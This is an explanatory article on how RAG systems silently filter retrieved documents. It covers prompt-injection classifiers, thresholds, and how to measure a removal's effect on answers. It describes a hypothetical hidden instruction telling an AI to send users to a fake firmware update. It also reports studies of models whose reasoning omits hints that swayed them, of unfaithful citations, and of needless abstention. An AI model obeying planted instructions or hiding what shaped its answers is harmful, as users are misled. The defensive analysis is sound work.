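# Silent filtering of retrieved documents and its effect on AI answers

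## How documents are found, checked and passed to a model

Silent filtering is the removal of text that an AI system has retrieved, without telling an affected party. That party may be the model that writes the answer, the user who reads it, the publisher of the text, or the operator (the organisation that runs the system and sets its filters). Silent filtering happens in systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which find documents relevant to a question and give them to a language model to base its answer on.

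On its own, a language model can draw only on its training data. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets it answer from today's news or a company's private files, and ChatGPT's web search, Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft 365 Copilot all use some form of it. RAG also puts text written by strangers into the model's input. Operators respond by using a context filter, which is any component that selects, after retrieval and before generation, which documents or passages are passed to the model.

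### One question, followed through

If a user asks whether their home router has a known security flaw, the system first turns the question into search terms. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT search typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for a search provider. The query here might be the router's model number and the word "vulnerability".

A retriever, which may be a web search engine or an index of private files, then ranks documents by relevance and returns the best k of them. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through web pages, uses k = 3, 5 and 10. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, put the number in current systems at 20 or fewer. For the router question the retriever returns five pages, in this order:

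1. The manufacturer's support page, which nobody has updated since the flaw came to light, and which lists no known security problems.
2. A shop's product page, which advertises the router as secure.
3. A magazine review from the year of release, whose testers found no weakness.
4. A security researcher's article that documents a real flaw and reprints the commands an intruder would use to open a back door.
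5. A forum thread in which somebody has hidden a line of white text on a white background, instructing any AI that reads the page to send the user to a fake firmware update.

Only the researcher's article contains the right answer, and only the forum thread contains an attack.

The context filter now checks the pages. Whatever survives becomes the retrieved context: the text of the found documents as it stands in the model's input. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, write the last step of an unfiltered system as

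answer = LLM(I ⊕ z₁ ⊕ z₂ ⊕ … ⊕ zₖ ⊕ q)

where I is the operator's standing instructions, the z terms are the retrieved pages, q is the question, and ⊕ means joining one text to the end of another. If a filter drops the researcher's article, the term z₄ disappears and the model computes an answer from the rest.

The answer usually comes with citations, which cover only the most relevant references, according to *Web search*, an OpenAI guide for developers. Developers can also request a list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer. Reasoning models can search, open a page, look for a phrase in it and search again, repeating these steps several times. A filter may therefore have to check many pages for a single answer.

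### Why operators filter

The main reason is that a model receives its instructions and its documents as a single stream of text. In an account of its own research, Microsoft says that models cannot reliably tell a user's trusted commands from untrusted outside data. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by hiding instructions to the model in a document, as the white line in the forum thread did. Even a plain text file can carry an injection. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that an injection can make an assistant search the user's own files and send what it finds to the attacker, or email phishing links to the user's colleagues under the user's name.

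It is less clear how often attackers do this in practice. Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a web archive whose snapshots hold two to three billion pages each, and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the injections it found were crude, and they included pranks, site owners' experiments and attempts to get a business recommended. The archive leaves out most social media, so the scan provides little evidence about attacks there. Google expects attempts to become more frequent and more skilful.

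Poisoning is the planting of false or manipulative documents where a system will retrieve them. These documents do not need to contain hidden instructions; a false but fluent article about the router would be enough. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the attacker never has to touch the model or the prompt the user sees.

Documents are also filtered for reasons unrelated to attackers. In a company, the retriever may turn up a salary file that the person asking has no right to open, and OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, documentation for an access-control system, warns that the model "will happily summarize it back to them". Data-protection law is another reason to filter. Microsoft gives the example of a firm that labels files "Personal" and bars Copilot from processing them, to lower the risk that data covered by the EU's General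 Data Protection Regulation ends up in summaries. Operators may also filter content that they do not want in their products or may not lawfully handle. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a commercial screening service whose customers can adjust the filters for hate speech, harassment and dangerous content, but cannot switch off the one for child sexual abuse material.

### What the filters read

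A trained classifier estimates how much a document's text resembles known attacks. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's classifier, checks documents for commands to falsify or hide information, create back doors, gather data, or commit fraud, among other things. Tinfoil, a smaller AI provider, offers a "safeguard model" that scans search results and fetched pages and filters out injection attempts before they reach the answering model.

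Any such reader can mistake a quoted attack for a real one, because the two look much alike. The researcher's article reprints back-door commands because it is about them. When Google scanned the web, a plain search for injection phrases returned mostly research papers, educational posts and security articles. Google had to add a second pass, in which its Gemini model judged whether the suspicious text belonged to the page's own narrative, and then a third by human reviewers, which isn't possible for an assistant that must answer within seconds.

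Agreement filters compare the documents with one another. In the method of Shen and colleagues, a model first answers the question from each of five documents separately. A second model then estimates the probability that the two answers in each pair contradict each other, and two documents count as conflicting if that probability is 0.5 or more. The filter keeps the largest set of documents with no conflicts, and breaks ties in favour of documents that the search engine ranked higher. In the paper's example, an attacker has corrupted two of the five documents, and the tie-break picks {1, 2, 3} over the equally large set {1, 2, 5}.

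On the router question, the first three pages would each yield "no known flaw", the researcher's article "yes", and the forum thread "yes, install this update". The largest consistent set is again {1, 2, 3}, so the filter removes both the attack and the correct answer. The paper proves that, with enough documents, its method almost certainly excludes every malicious one, provided that attackers control no more than a fifth of them and that the test seldom finds a contradiction between two honest documents. The router case meets the first condition but not the second, because three honest pages are out of date and contradict the researcher's article.

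Statistical outlier tests look for a document that differs from its neighbours or from ordinary prose. One common measure is perplexity, roughly how hard a text is for a language model to predict. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits each text in two and compares the perplexity of the halves, since perplexity is expected to vary more within clumsy planted text than within normal writing. Choudhary and colleagues instead estimate each page's influence on the answer. Their filter measures how much attention (the internal weighting a model gives to each piece of its input) each page receives from the words of the answer, and converts this into a share of the total. If the shares are too uneven, it removes the page with the largest share and measures again. It stops when the shares even out or it has removed as many pages as the operator thinks an attacker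 could have planted. Choudhary and colleagues caution that attention is a proxy for influence and doesn't prove it.

Rules based on origin or permission apply regardless of a document's content. A developer who uses OpenAI's search tool can name up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains. OpenFGA's filter checks the retriever's candidates against the list of documents the user may view and passes on only those that are on it; Microsoft describes Copilot's searches as "security trimmed" in the same way. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) reports that administrators can now stop Copilot from using any email sent from outside the organisation. The article mentions EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack that reached Copilot through such an email. The rule will stop similar attacks however well they are disguised, but it will also keep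 Copilot from using legitimate email from customers and suppliers.

### The threshold and the two errors

Classifiers and statistical tests produce a number, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the filter acts. Suppose a classifier scores the forum thread at 0.97, the researcher's article at 0.62 and the other three pages below 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter removes the thread and the article. At 0.9, it removes only the thread, which is the right result. At 0.99, it removes nothing, and the fake update reaches the model.

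A missed attack is a malicious document that the filter lets through. A false positive is a legitimate document that the filter removes as dangerous. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents that it removes at the threshold in use. For a given filter, lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false positives, so reducing both requires a better filter.

Google Cloud offers the choice as three settings. "High" acts only on near-certain violations, "Low and above" acts on even the slightest sign of one, and "Medium and above" falls between them. For prompt injection, the documentation suggests that "Low and above" may suit cases where a missed attack is critical, but it advises customers to start with one of the other two settings to limit false positives.

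Researchers often accept that a filter will flag some clean documents. Choudhary and colleagues measured how uneven the attention shares were in clean sets of pages, and set their threshold at the average plus one standard deviation. If those measurements followed a bell curve, about one clean set in six would exceed the threshold. In the perplexity test, the operator chooses a significance level, which is the share of clean texts the test will flag as long as the documents in live use resemble the clean sample used to set the limits.

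### What can happen to a flagged document

The simplest response is to drop the whole document. Another is to cut only the suspect passage, which *PISanitizer* (2025) defines as removing the injected words from the context before the model reads the rest. The forum thread would lose its white line but keep its human conversation, and the researcher's article would lose the reprinted commands but might still convey that the flaw exists. Very simple tools can cut passages effectively. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), a filter of keywords and text patterns reduced the rate at which models followed planted instructions from 87.7% to 12.6%, averaged over 17 types of injection and six models, and kept all of the clean text. Those instructions were planted in test documents, though, and Google's experience suggests that the same patterns would also match articles about injection. *ResumeShield*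 (2026), a defence for software that screens job applications, marks each cut in the model's input to show that something was removed.

An operator can also keep the text and warn the model about it. Microsoft's version, called Spotlighting, puts random delimiters around the document, inserts a special character between all its words, or converts the whole text into an encoding such as base64. The operator then instructs the model not to obey anything in text marked this way. In Microsoft's experiments with GPT-family models, the technique cut the success rate of injections from over 50% to below 2%, and the models still did their tasks. However, encoded documents take up more of the model's input, and large ones may no longer fit.

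At the other extreme, the system blocks the entire answer. In an example from Google Cloud, a model summarises web content and includes a link to a known phishing site, so the service withholds the whole summary. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a graded scheme used by the Gemini assistant. If every file or email involved contains malicious instructions, Gemini gives no answer. If only some do, the system filters out the unsafe content and answers from the rest. If none do, the answer goes through unchanged.

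Microsoft's and Google Cloud's classifiers can both run in a mode that records a detection but lets the text pass. Operators use this mode for testing and for finding false positives. Microsoft notes that when a sensitivity label bars Copilot from processing a file, the answer can still cite the file even though Copilot has not read its content.

### The case for filtering

Microsoft and Google each present their filter as one defence among several. Microsoft sorts its defences into those that prevent an injection, those that detect one and those that limit the damage when the others fail. It prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack cannot succeed, to probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. Permission checks are deterministic, but detecting an injection by reading the text is probabilistic, and Microsoft calls guaranteed detection an open research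 problem. Its classifier is meant to catch some of the injections that get past the other layers and to make attacks harder. Google also combines its classifiers with other defences, so that attacks take more resources or are easier to spot. It trains Gemini on adversarial examples, surrounds documents with reminders to stick to the user's task, strips suspicious links and asks the user to confirm risky actions. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that injection cannot be solved once and then left alone. Google keeps retraining its classifiers on new attacks, and it can deploy a simple pattern rule before the retraining is finished.

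Another reason to check documents at this late stage is that few published defences act earlier. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 describe attacks that begin by planting material before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers describe defences that act that early. Much of the poisoned material that enters a collection will therefore still be there when the retriever runs.

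Filters can make a large difference at that point. Choudhary and colleagues planted one injected passage among ten and asked Llama 2, a small model from 2023, questions about current affairs. Without a filter, it gave the attacker's answer 88.2% of the time and a correct one 5.8% of the time. With their filter, the attacker's answer fell to between 1.6% and 5.0%, depending on the settings, and correct answers rose to about 60%. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer less often, 33.4% of the time without the filter, and the filter still helped. Attackers who knew the filter and optimised against it got through up to 35% of the time, but this took a great deal of computation.

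The same paper readily accepts false positives because losing a few honest passages rarely changes the answer when most of the retrieved text is clean. This argument depends on redundancy, and the paper explicitly assumes that at least two honest passages support the correct answer. It concedes that when very few do, those passages may themselves draw unusual attention and be filtered out. The assumption is probably safe for most questions put to a web search engine, but it fails for the router, where one page out of five has the answer and that page is full of attack commands.

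## What makes filtering silent, and how its influence on an answer is measured

### Silent to whom

A removal is silent to a party if that party gets no sign that the system took out retrieved text. For example, if a filter drops the security researcher's article about the router, the removal may be silent to the user, the researcher and the model, but not to an operator who has a log entry recording it.

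An operator can break the silence with a removal marker, which is a note in the model's input that something is missing, or with a removal notice, which is a message to a user or publisher. The removals in this table are illustrative:

| Removal | Model | User | Publisher | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier drops a web page and logs the decision | not told | not told | not told | told |
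| A filter cuts a passage, leaves a removal marker and logs the cut | told | not told | not told | told |
| An app shows a removal notice under an answer that the model wrote without a marker | not told | told | not told | told |
| The operator writes to a site's owner about a flagged page | not told | not told | told | told |
| An outside screening service drops a page and returns only the others | not told | not told | not told | not told |

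In the second row, the user finds out only if the model mentions the marker. In the last row, the operator buys screening from another company and receives only the pages that pass, so it knows as little about the filtering as its users do.

Filtering is still silent if the operator gives only a general warning. Users who read on a help page that the service filters web pages still can't tell which answers had a source removed.

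Systems can also disclose filtering to different degrees. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that flags withheld material separately from whether the evidence supports a claim. Another component then checks which status message the recipient may see, since even revealing that something is missing could leak protected information.

### Influence as a distance between two distributions

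The influence of a removal is the difference between the answers the model would give with all the retrieved documents and the answers it gives with only those the filter keeps. In the notation of *SKILL-RAG* (2025), a method for filtering out unhelpful documents, these are LLM(q, C) and LLM(q, C \ C′), where q is the question, C is the set of retrieved documents and C′ is the part the filter removes.

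Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers on different runs. The comparison is therefore between two probability distributions, and total variation distance is a simple measure of how far apart they are:

influence = ½ Σₐ | P(a | q, C) − P(a | q, C \ C′) |

The sum runs over all possible answers a. When one answer loses probability, others gain the same amount, so the sum counts every shift twice, and the factor of one half corrects for this. The result is 0 if the removal does not change the distribution and 1 if the two distributions have no answer in common.

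Suppose the model, given all five pages about the router, gives answer A ("it has a known flaw") 80% of the time and answer B ("no known flaw") 20% of the time. After the filter drops the researcher's article, A falls to 30% and B rises to 70%. The distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so half of the probability has moved from A to B.

An auditor who ran each version only once could easily miss this. The two answers would match 38% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), and the removal would then seem to have had no effect. The auditor could also easily make the opposite mistake. If the removal had no effect and both versions stayed at 80% and 20%, two single runs would still disagree 32% of the time. With 20 runs of each version, two samples from the same 80/20 distribution would still be about 0.1 apart on average, and reducing this to 0.02 takes around 500 runs of each.

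The distance measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose instead that A falls from 80% to 30%, B rises from 20% to 40%, and in the remaining 30% of runs the model abstains, meaning it replies that it cannot answer from the information it has. The distance is again 0.5, but this change is probably better for the user, who is now less likely to be told that a vulnerable router is safe. Whether a filter helps or harms depends on which answers became more likely and which became less likely.

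Real answers are also paragraphs rather than a choice between A and B, so someone has to decide which answers count as the same. A coarse grouping could hide an important change, such as from "install the manufacturer's update" to "there is a flaw, but no fix". *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) avoids fixed groups by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the two collections of embeddings to estimate how far the answers have shifted and whether chance could explain the difference. The method has to assume that the embeddings match human judgements of similarity, and it works only as well as they do.

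Counting how often the most likely answer changes is simpler but cruder. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85. The top answer is still "yes", so a count of changed answers misses the shift, while the total variation distance is 0.1. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) also argues for measuring the whole distribution. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) had already done so in a different unit. It scores a context by how much information it adds about the answer, and a context that leaves the distribution unchanged scores zero.

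One alternative to total variation distance is Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Yang and colleagues use among other measures. It has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if removing a document makes a previously possible answer impossible. A filter could well do this, for example by removing the only page that contains a particular serial number. Total variation distance never exceeds 1 and is easier to interpret as a share of answers.

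### Controls, and who can run the comparison

When removing a document changes an answer, the change may have little to do with what the document contained. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, so the first result can't simply be attributed to gender. Models are sensitive to almost any edit, so the paper recommends comparing the edit of interest with a harmless one of similar length. For a filter, a suitable control would be removing an irrelevant passage about as long as the one the filter took out. If both removals change the answers equally, the filter still affects what the user is told, but the content of the removed document probably wasn't the cause.

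Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show how badly a measurement can mislead without a control. They pasted four words from a model's own answer into one of the retrieved passages, asked again, and counted how often the model cited that passage. One version of the test used passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time with the pasted words, but it cited all of them without the pasted words.

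The comparison must also include the removal's later effects. Some systems might replace the removed document with the page that ranked sixth, so the model loses one document and gains another. A model that searches repeatedly may base its next query on what it has just read, so a removal at the first step can change every later search. The document therefore has to be restored at the step where it was removed, and every later step rerun, because restoring it only at the last step would understate the effect.

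All of this requires the removed text. The operator has it when filtering and can keep it, but users and publishers cannot put the document back and rerun the same question. They could add it to a prompt by hand, but only if they knew which document was missing, and they still would not know what else the model had read.

### Why the answer shows no sign of the removal

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but readers can't rely on it to show a filter's influence, because it is an imperfect record even of what the model did see. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) added hints, such as signs of which answer the user favoured, to 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the 12 open-weight models acknowledged it in their reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier research found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39%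 for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work by Young, three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

An unreported hint is still in the model's input, so an auditor can find it there, and better training might teach the model to mention it. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, which suggests that a reader with access to the reasoning can recover much of what the answer omits. Neither better training nor access to the reasoning can help when the model never received the document. Suppose the retriever finds four pages one day and the filter removes none. On another day, it finds the same four plus a fifth, which the filter removes without a marker. The model's input is identical on both days, so any given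 reasoning or answer has the same probability on each, and a reader can't use what the model writes to tell the two days apart.

The model may still infer that a document is missing if the remaining text suggests it, for example if a forum post quotes the researcher's article. But the same post would be there if the retriever had failed to find the article, so the model could report that something seems to be missing without being able to identify filtering as the cause.

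Citations don't reveal filtering either, because they can list only the documents that passed the filter. OpenAI describes its longer "sources" list both as all the addresses retrieved during a search and as all those the model consulted. These descriptions agree only if there is no filter between the search and the model. xAI's developer documentation, *Citations*, describes a similar list of every source the agent encountered, including those it didn't use in the answer. Such lists are useful for checking what a model received, but an address could be missing for many reasons.

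Even a citation to a surviving page may not show where a statement came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a correct citation, where the page supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model also relied on that page. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan got lower figures with a 7-billion-parameter model. When they pasted the four words into a passage the model had not cited, the citation moved to that passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 3% on a web-based set. The page that supported the claim was still available in these cases.

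Some cited statements come from the model's training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, detected these by replacing a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. If the model repeated the original fact, it must have answered from memory. Across six fairly small models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. In the four models that cited regularly, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation. The rates depend on the test, since models answered from memory more often when the false date was far from the true one. A standard automatic check of whether the passages supported the claim did no better than chance at identifying which claims came from memory.

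This matters for filtering because a model that already knows about the router's flaw could still describe it correctly after the researcher's article is filtered out, and cite one of the other pages instead. Filtering would then have little influence on the answer, but the citation would be wrong and the researcher would lose the credit.

### What attribution methods can test

Attribution methods test which parts of the input led to an answer. *ContextCite*, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), splits the context into sentences, removes random subsets of them and records how the probability of the original answer changes. After 32 trials, it fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight, which serves as a score for how much that sentence contributed. A simpler method, leave-one-out, deletes one source at a time.

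Both start from the context that the model received, so they can't score a document that the filter had already removed. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) proposes a way to divide revenue among the publishers behind an AI summary. A Shapley value shares out a total according to what each participant adds to every possible group of the others. Any document outside the set used for the summary has a value of zero by definition, so the researcher's article would get the same score as an irrelevant page.

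The limitation lies in the input, and an operator could overcome it by restoring the removed documents before running the method. But deleting sources one at a time understates the importance of facts that appear more than once. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Fact, Many Places*, using questions about long documents that repeated a fact, for example by giving the same number in a chart and a sentence. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers masked the standard location of the fact but became wrong when they masked all known copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect *ContextCite*'s linear model to fail in the same situation.

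The reverse can happen with questions that require several facts. In *CUE-R* (2026), removing two supporting documents together did far more damage than removing either one. If a filter drops several pages, its effect therefore has to be measured by restoring them all together, because adding up each page's separate score could be very misleading.

### Other ways a document can be missing

Silent filtering keeps a document from the model after the system has retrieved it. Other losses happen earlier, though their effect on the user may be the same. The search can miss the document, or rank it sixth when the system takes only five. If a publisher blocks the crawlers that collect pages for an index, or puts an article behind a paywall, there may be nothing for the search to find. Because a filtered document has already been retrieved, the system can log its removal, and researchers can measure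 the filter's influence on the answer by putting the exact text back. To study a retrieval miss, they first have to work out which document the search should have found.

Limits on length are a borderline case. OpenAI lets developers choose how much material from search results reaches the model. A system that fetches a page and then cuts off the end to save space has removed retrieved text, and that removal can count as silent filtering because the definition doesn't depend on the reason for it.

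A refusal is easier to distinguish from silent filtering, since the user can see that there is no answer. The reason may still be hidden. If Gemini declines to answer because of malicious files and doesn't explain why, the user might blame the question. *Guardrail Shadow Effects in Retrieval-Augmented Systems* describes a related problem, in which safety layers that act after retrieval make answers vaguer and less useful even though the documents were good. In that case, the model may have received every document, so restoring one would change nothing.

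The broadest of the neighbouring ideas is invisible source skew. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, use the term for the gradual shaping of an information environment by AI companies' routine decisions about which sources to retrieve, which to maintain and which datasets to acquire. Their examples come from three places:

- At retrieval, a system can abruptly stop drawing on a source it used heavily, as appears to have happened with ChatGPT and Reddit.
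- At the source, a site can stop updating while AI systems go on citing it. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's models, appears not to have changed an article since April 24, 2026, and more than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting in its queue.
- In training data, one company can acquire material that nobody else has. Google bid $10 million for the internal records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails.

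Klonick and DiResta describe patterns that build up over many answers, while silent filtering happens during the production of a single answer. Skew also doesn't require any removal, since nobody removed Grokipedia's articles. The two overlap if a filter keeps dropping the same kind of source. A classifier that often mistakes security articles for attacks would, over thousands of questions, cause users to learn more about security from manufacturers and shops. Outsiders could perhaps notice a decline in citations to security sites, as analysts did with Reddit, but they couldn't tell from citation counts alone that a filter was the cause.

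### Hard cases

When a filter removes a real attack and the answer improves, this is still silent filtering if nobody tells the user, and its influence can be very large. In the experiment by Choudhary and colleagues with Llama 2, the drop in the attacker's answer alone puts the average distance at 0.83 or more. A filter can be silent and influential without doing anything wrong. Removing text can also help when there is no attacker. Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved answers on several benchmarks by keeping only the most relevant parts of the context.

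A filter can silently remove a duplicate with almost no influence on the answer. This is probably common, because retrievers tend to return pages that repeat one another. In one benchmark that Yuan and colleagues examined, 52% of questions had at least one required fact that several retrieved passages each supplied. But a filter that reacts to particular wording is likely to remove all the copies together, and the influence may then be large even if removing any single copy would have changed little. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) also cites work in which repetition acted as a tiebreaker between contradictory claims, so removing one duplicate could change the answer when sources disagree.

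*A passage is cut from a page that the answer still cites.* A log that records only whole documents would list this page as read, and a user who follows the citation would find a page that differs from the one the model received. The definition of silent filtering therefore has to cover passages as well as documents. A single tool can also mark some cuts and leave others unmarked. The markers in *ResumeShield* make the removal of suspicious instructions "auditable rather than silent", but before that step the tool discards hidden text, comments and other material that a browser wouldn't display. If *PISanitizer* deletes only the injected words, the citation still fairly represents the page's legitimate content. If it also deletes a sentence that the researcher needed to explain the flaw, the citation credits the researcher with a page whose explanation the model received only in part.

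*A document is withheld because the user lacks permission.* *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents in companies, includes a case in which an agent must advise whether to go ahead with a business deal. The files the user may open support proceeding with caution, but a restricted memo reveals an uninsured liability that makes blocking the deal the right advice. An agent that answers from the permitted files alone can cite them accurately and still mislead the user, since accurate citations do not show that the evidence was sufficient. In this case, one of the permitted files mentions that restricted material exists, so an agent that notices this could warn the user without a removal marker.

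Permission checks can also happen at different stages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems that exclude forbidden files during the search, keep them in separate collections, or retrieve everything and then drop what the user may not see. Only the last design removes retrieved text, so only it is silent filtering in the strict sense, though the user gets the same answer with all three. Tallam's method covers every design because it compares the permitted files with all the files relevant to the task. In a real company, only somebody with access to the restricted memo could run that comparison, and the result might have to stay confidential, because a user who saw a distance of 0.9 would learn that the memo exists and changes the advice.

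## What a model answers when a document is missing

Suppose a filter has dropped the security researcher's article, and the model must still tell the user whether the router has a known flaw. The reply can take four forms:

- The model abstains.
- It answers from memory, if its training data covered the flaw.
- It follows a wrong document that remains. The manufacturer's out-of-date page lists no problems, so the user hears that the router is safe. If the forum thread also got past the filter, the model may recommend the fake update.
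- It gives a fluent but incomplete answer, perhaps a summary of the magazine's tests and the shop's claims, with nothing about the back door.

When a document is missing, the answer the user gets depends on the model's instructions, the remaining text, what the model learned in training, and whether it can search again.

Incomplete answers can be the hardest to notice. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a system that answered questions about court judgments, company reports and medical records. The system was asked for the sentences of two defendants, but the retrieved passages gave only one. The model replied that M. Cooper had received four years and left out Y. Nelson. When asked which of two other defendants had the longer sentence, the model named G. Torres, who had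 received four years, and mentioned that the context did not give H. Price's sentence. The system had found the passage that gave Price eight years, but its reranker, which re-sorts retrieved passages and drops those with low scores, had removed it.

A reranker with a cut-off is a context filter, although it selects for relevance rather than safety. In both cases the user could have noticed that information was missing, because the question named two people. A user who asks whether a router has "any problems" can't check the answer this way, because the question doesn't name the problems it should cover.

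### Search agents with the answer deleted

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) reports the experiment closest to silent filtering. It tested AI agents with a search tool on 557 questions that Wikipedia can answer: 257 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. The agents could search up to eight times. Each agent answered every question twice, first with access to all 21 million passages and then with a filter on the search results. The filter deleted the articles that held the answer, along with any other passage containing the answer's wording. Lower-ranked passages filled the gaps, so the agents always saw a full list, and nobody told them about the deletion.

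The table gives the results in per cent, with Natural Questions before the slash and HotpotQA after it. The last three columns don't always add up to 100 because some runs ended without an answer.

| Agent | Correct, nothing deleted | Correct after deletion | Wrong after deletion | Abstained after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.5 / 28.0 | 4.3 / 3.3 | 79.0 / 84.3 | 15.2 / 12.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.8 / 32.0 | 5.8 / 3.3 | 69.6 / 55.0 | 21.4 / 41.3 |
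| Search-R1 | 38.5 / 40.3 | 5.1 / 3.0 | 94.2 / 97.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6 / 54.0 | 14.8 / 9.3 | 50.6 / 48.7 | 15.6 / 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.7 / 57.0 | 35.0 / 28.3 | 35.0 / 47.7 | 0.8 / 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.1 / 58.3 | 41.6 / 41.3 | 52.9 / 49.7 | 0.4 / 2.0 |

The two larger Claude models almost never abstained. Opus 5.5 still answered more than 40% of the questions correctly, and it must have done so from memory, since no passage it saw contained the answer. The deletion lowered its accuracy by 12.5 and 17.0 percentage points, compared with 28.8 and 44.7 for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Memory helped Opus because the questions concern facts that have been on Wikipedia for years, but it would help little with a router flaw discovered last month.

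Opus 5.5 was wrong on about half the questions after the deletion, but it also failed to score on 45.9% and 41.7% of them with every page available. Chandradevan and colleagues treat the error rates as upper bounds because the scoring requires a particular string of words and so rejects some good answers. The drop in correct answers is a better measure of the deletion's effect.

Across the agents, 65% of the wrong answers copied a phrase from one of the irrelevant passages that remained. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to search, guessed every time. Its training rewarded exact matches and gave nothing for "unknown", so it did not encourage abstaining.

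When the researchers told Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" unless it had supporting evidence, its abstentions on Natural Questions rose from 0.4% to 21.4%. Its correct answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%, so nearly all the new abstentions replaced correct answers. The same instruction worked better for Sonnet 5.5 on HotpotQA, where wrong answers fell by 7.4 percentage points and correct answers by 2.6.

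The experiment used an artificial filter that removed every page containing the answer and no others. A safety filter removes pages that look dangerous, so it may leave the same fact on other pages. No published test appears to combine a deployed safety filter with a frontier model that can search again. The results for Opus and Sonnet are the nearest substitute, and they probably overstate the damage on topics that many pages cover.

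When a document is missing, copies of the answer in other retrieved passages can make a large difference to a model's accuracy. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, examined sets of retrieved passages that lacked the document marked as containing the answer. The answer still appeared in 28% of these sets with the weakest of four retrievers and 72% with the strongest. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 62% to 67% of questions correctly when the answer was still present, compared with 23% to 30% when the passages were insufficient.

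### What makes a model abstain

An instruction to answer only from retrieved documents can make a model abstain on questions it could have answered unaided. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 37 questions about well-known subjects. The model was right 83.7% of the time when it had no documents and was told to use its own knowledge. It was right 77.6% of the time when it had the normal retrieved documents and was told to answer only from them. When those documents were replaced with three true but unrelated passages, under the same instruction, the model abstained in all 147 runs.

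The first comparison is unreliable because the instruction changed, and results from one small model may not generalize to others. But the fall from 77.6% to 0% happened under a single instruction, so the documents must have caused it. If an operator tells a model to answer only from its sources and then filters out the only useful one, the model may abstain even when it learned the answer in training. The user would then have been better off if the system had removed every document and let the model answer freely.

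*MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for research groups, reports a similar loss in newer models. Qwen3.6 abstained on 22.6% of questions without retrieved abstracts and on 74.9% with five in the input. For Qwen3.8, the rate rose from 4.0% to 49.8%. When the search missed the relevant paper, the models treated the information as unavailable and did not try to recall it. Both scored worse with documents than without. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, also scored worse with documents, but because it stopped without giving a final answer on 162 of 199 questions.

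A model should abstain when neither the retrieved documents nor its training data contain the answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests this with 300 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. Each concerns a feature that the game's wiki first described after March 2025, and the models could search only an older copy of the wiki. The test covered 27 models, some both with and without a reasoning mode, for 40 configurations. Retrieving five passages raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of the 40, compared with no retrieval. Documents that lack the answer can therefore make a model more likely to abstain correctly. Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at abstaining.

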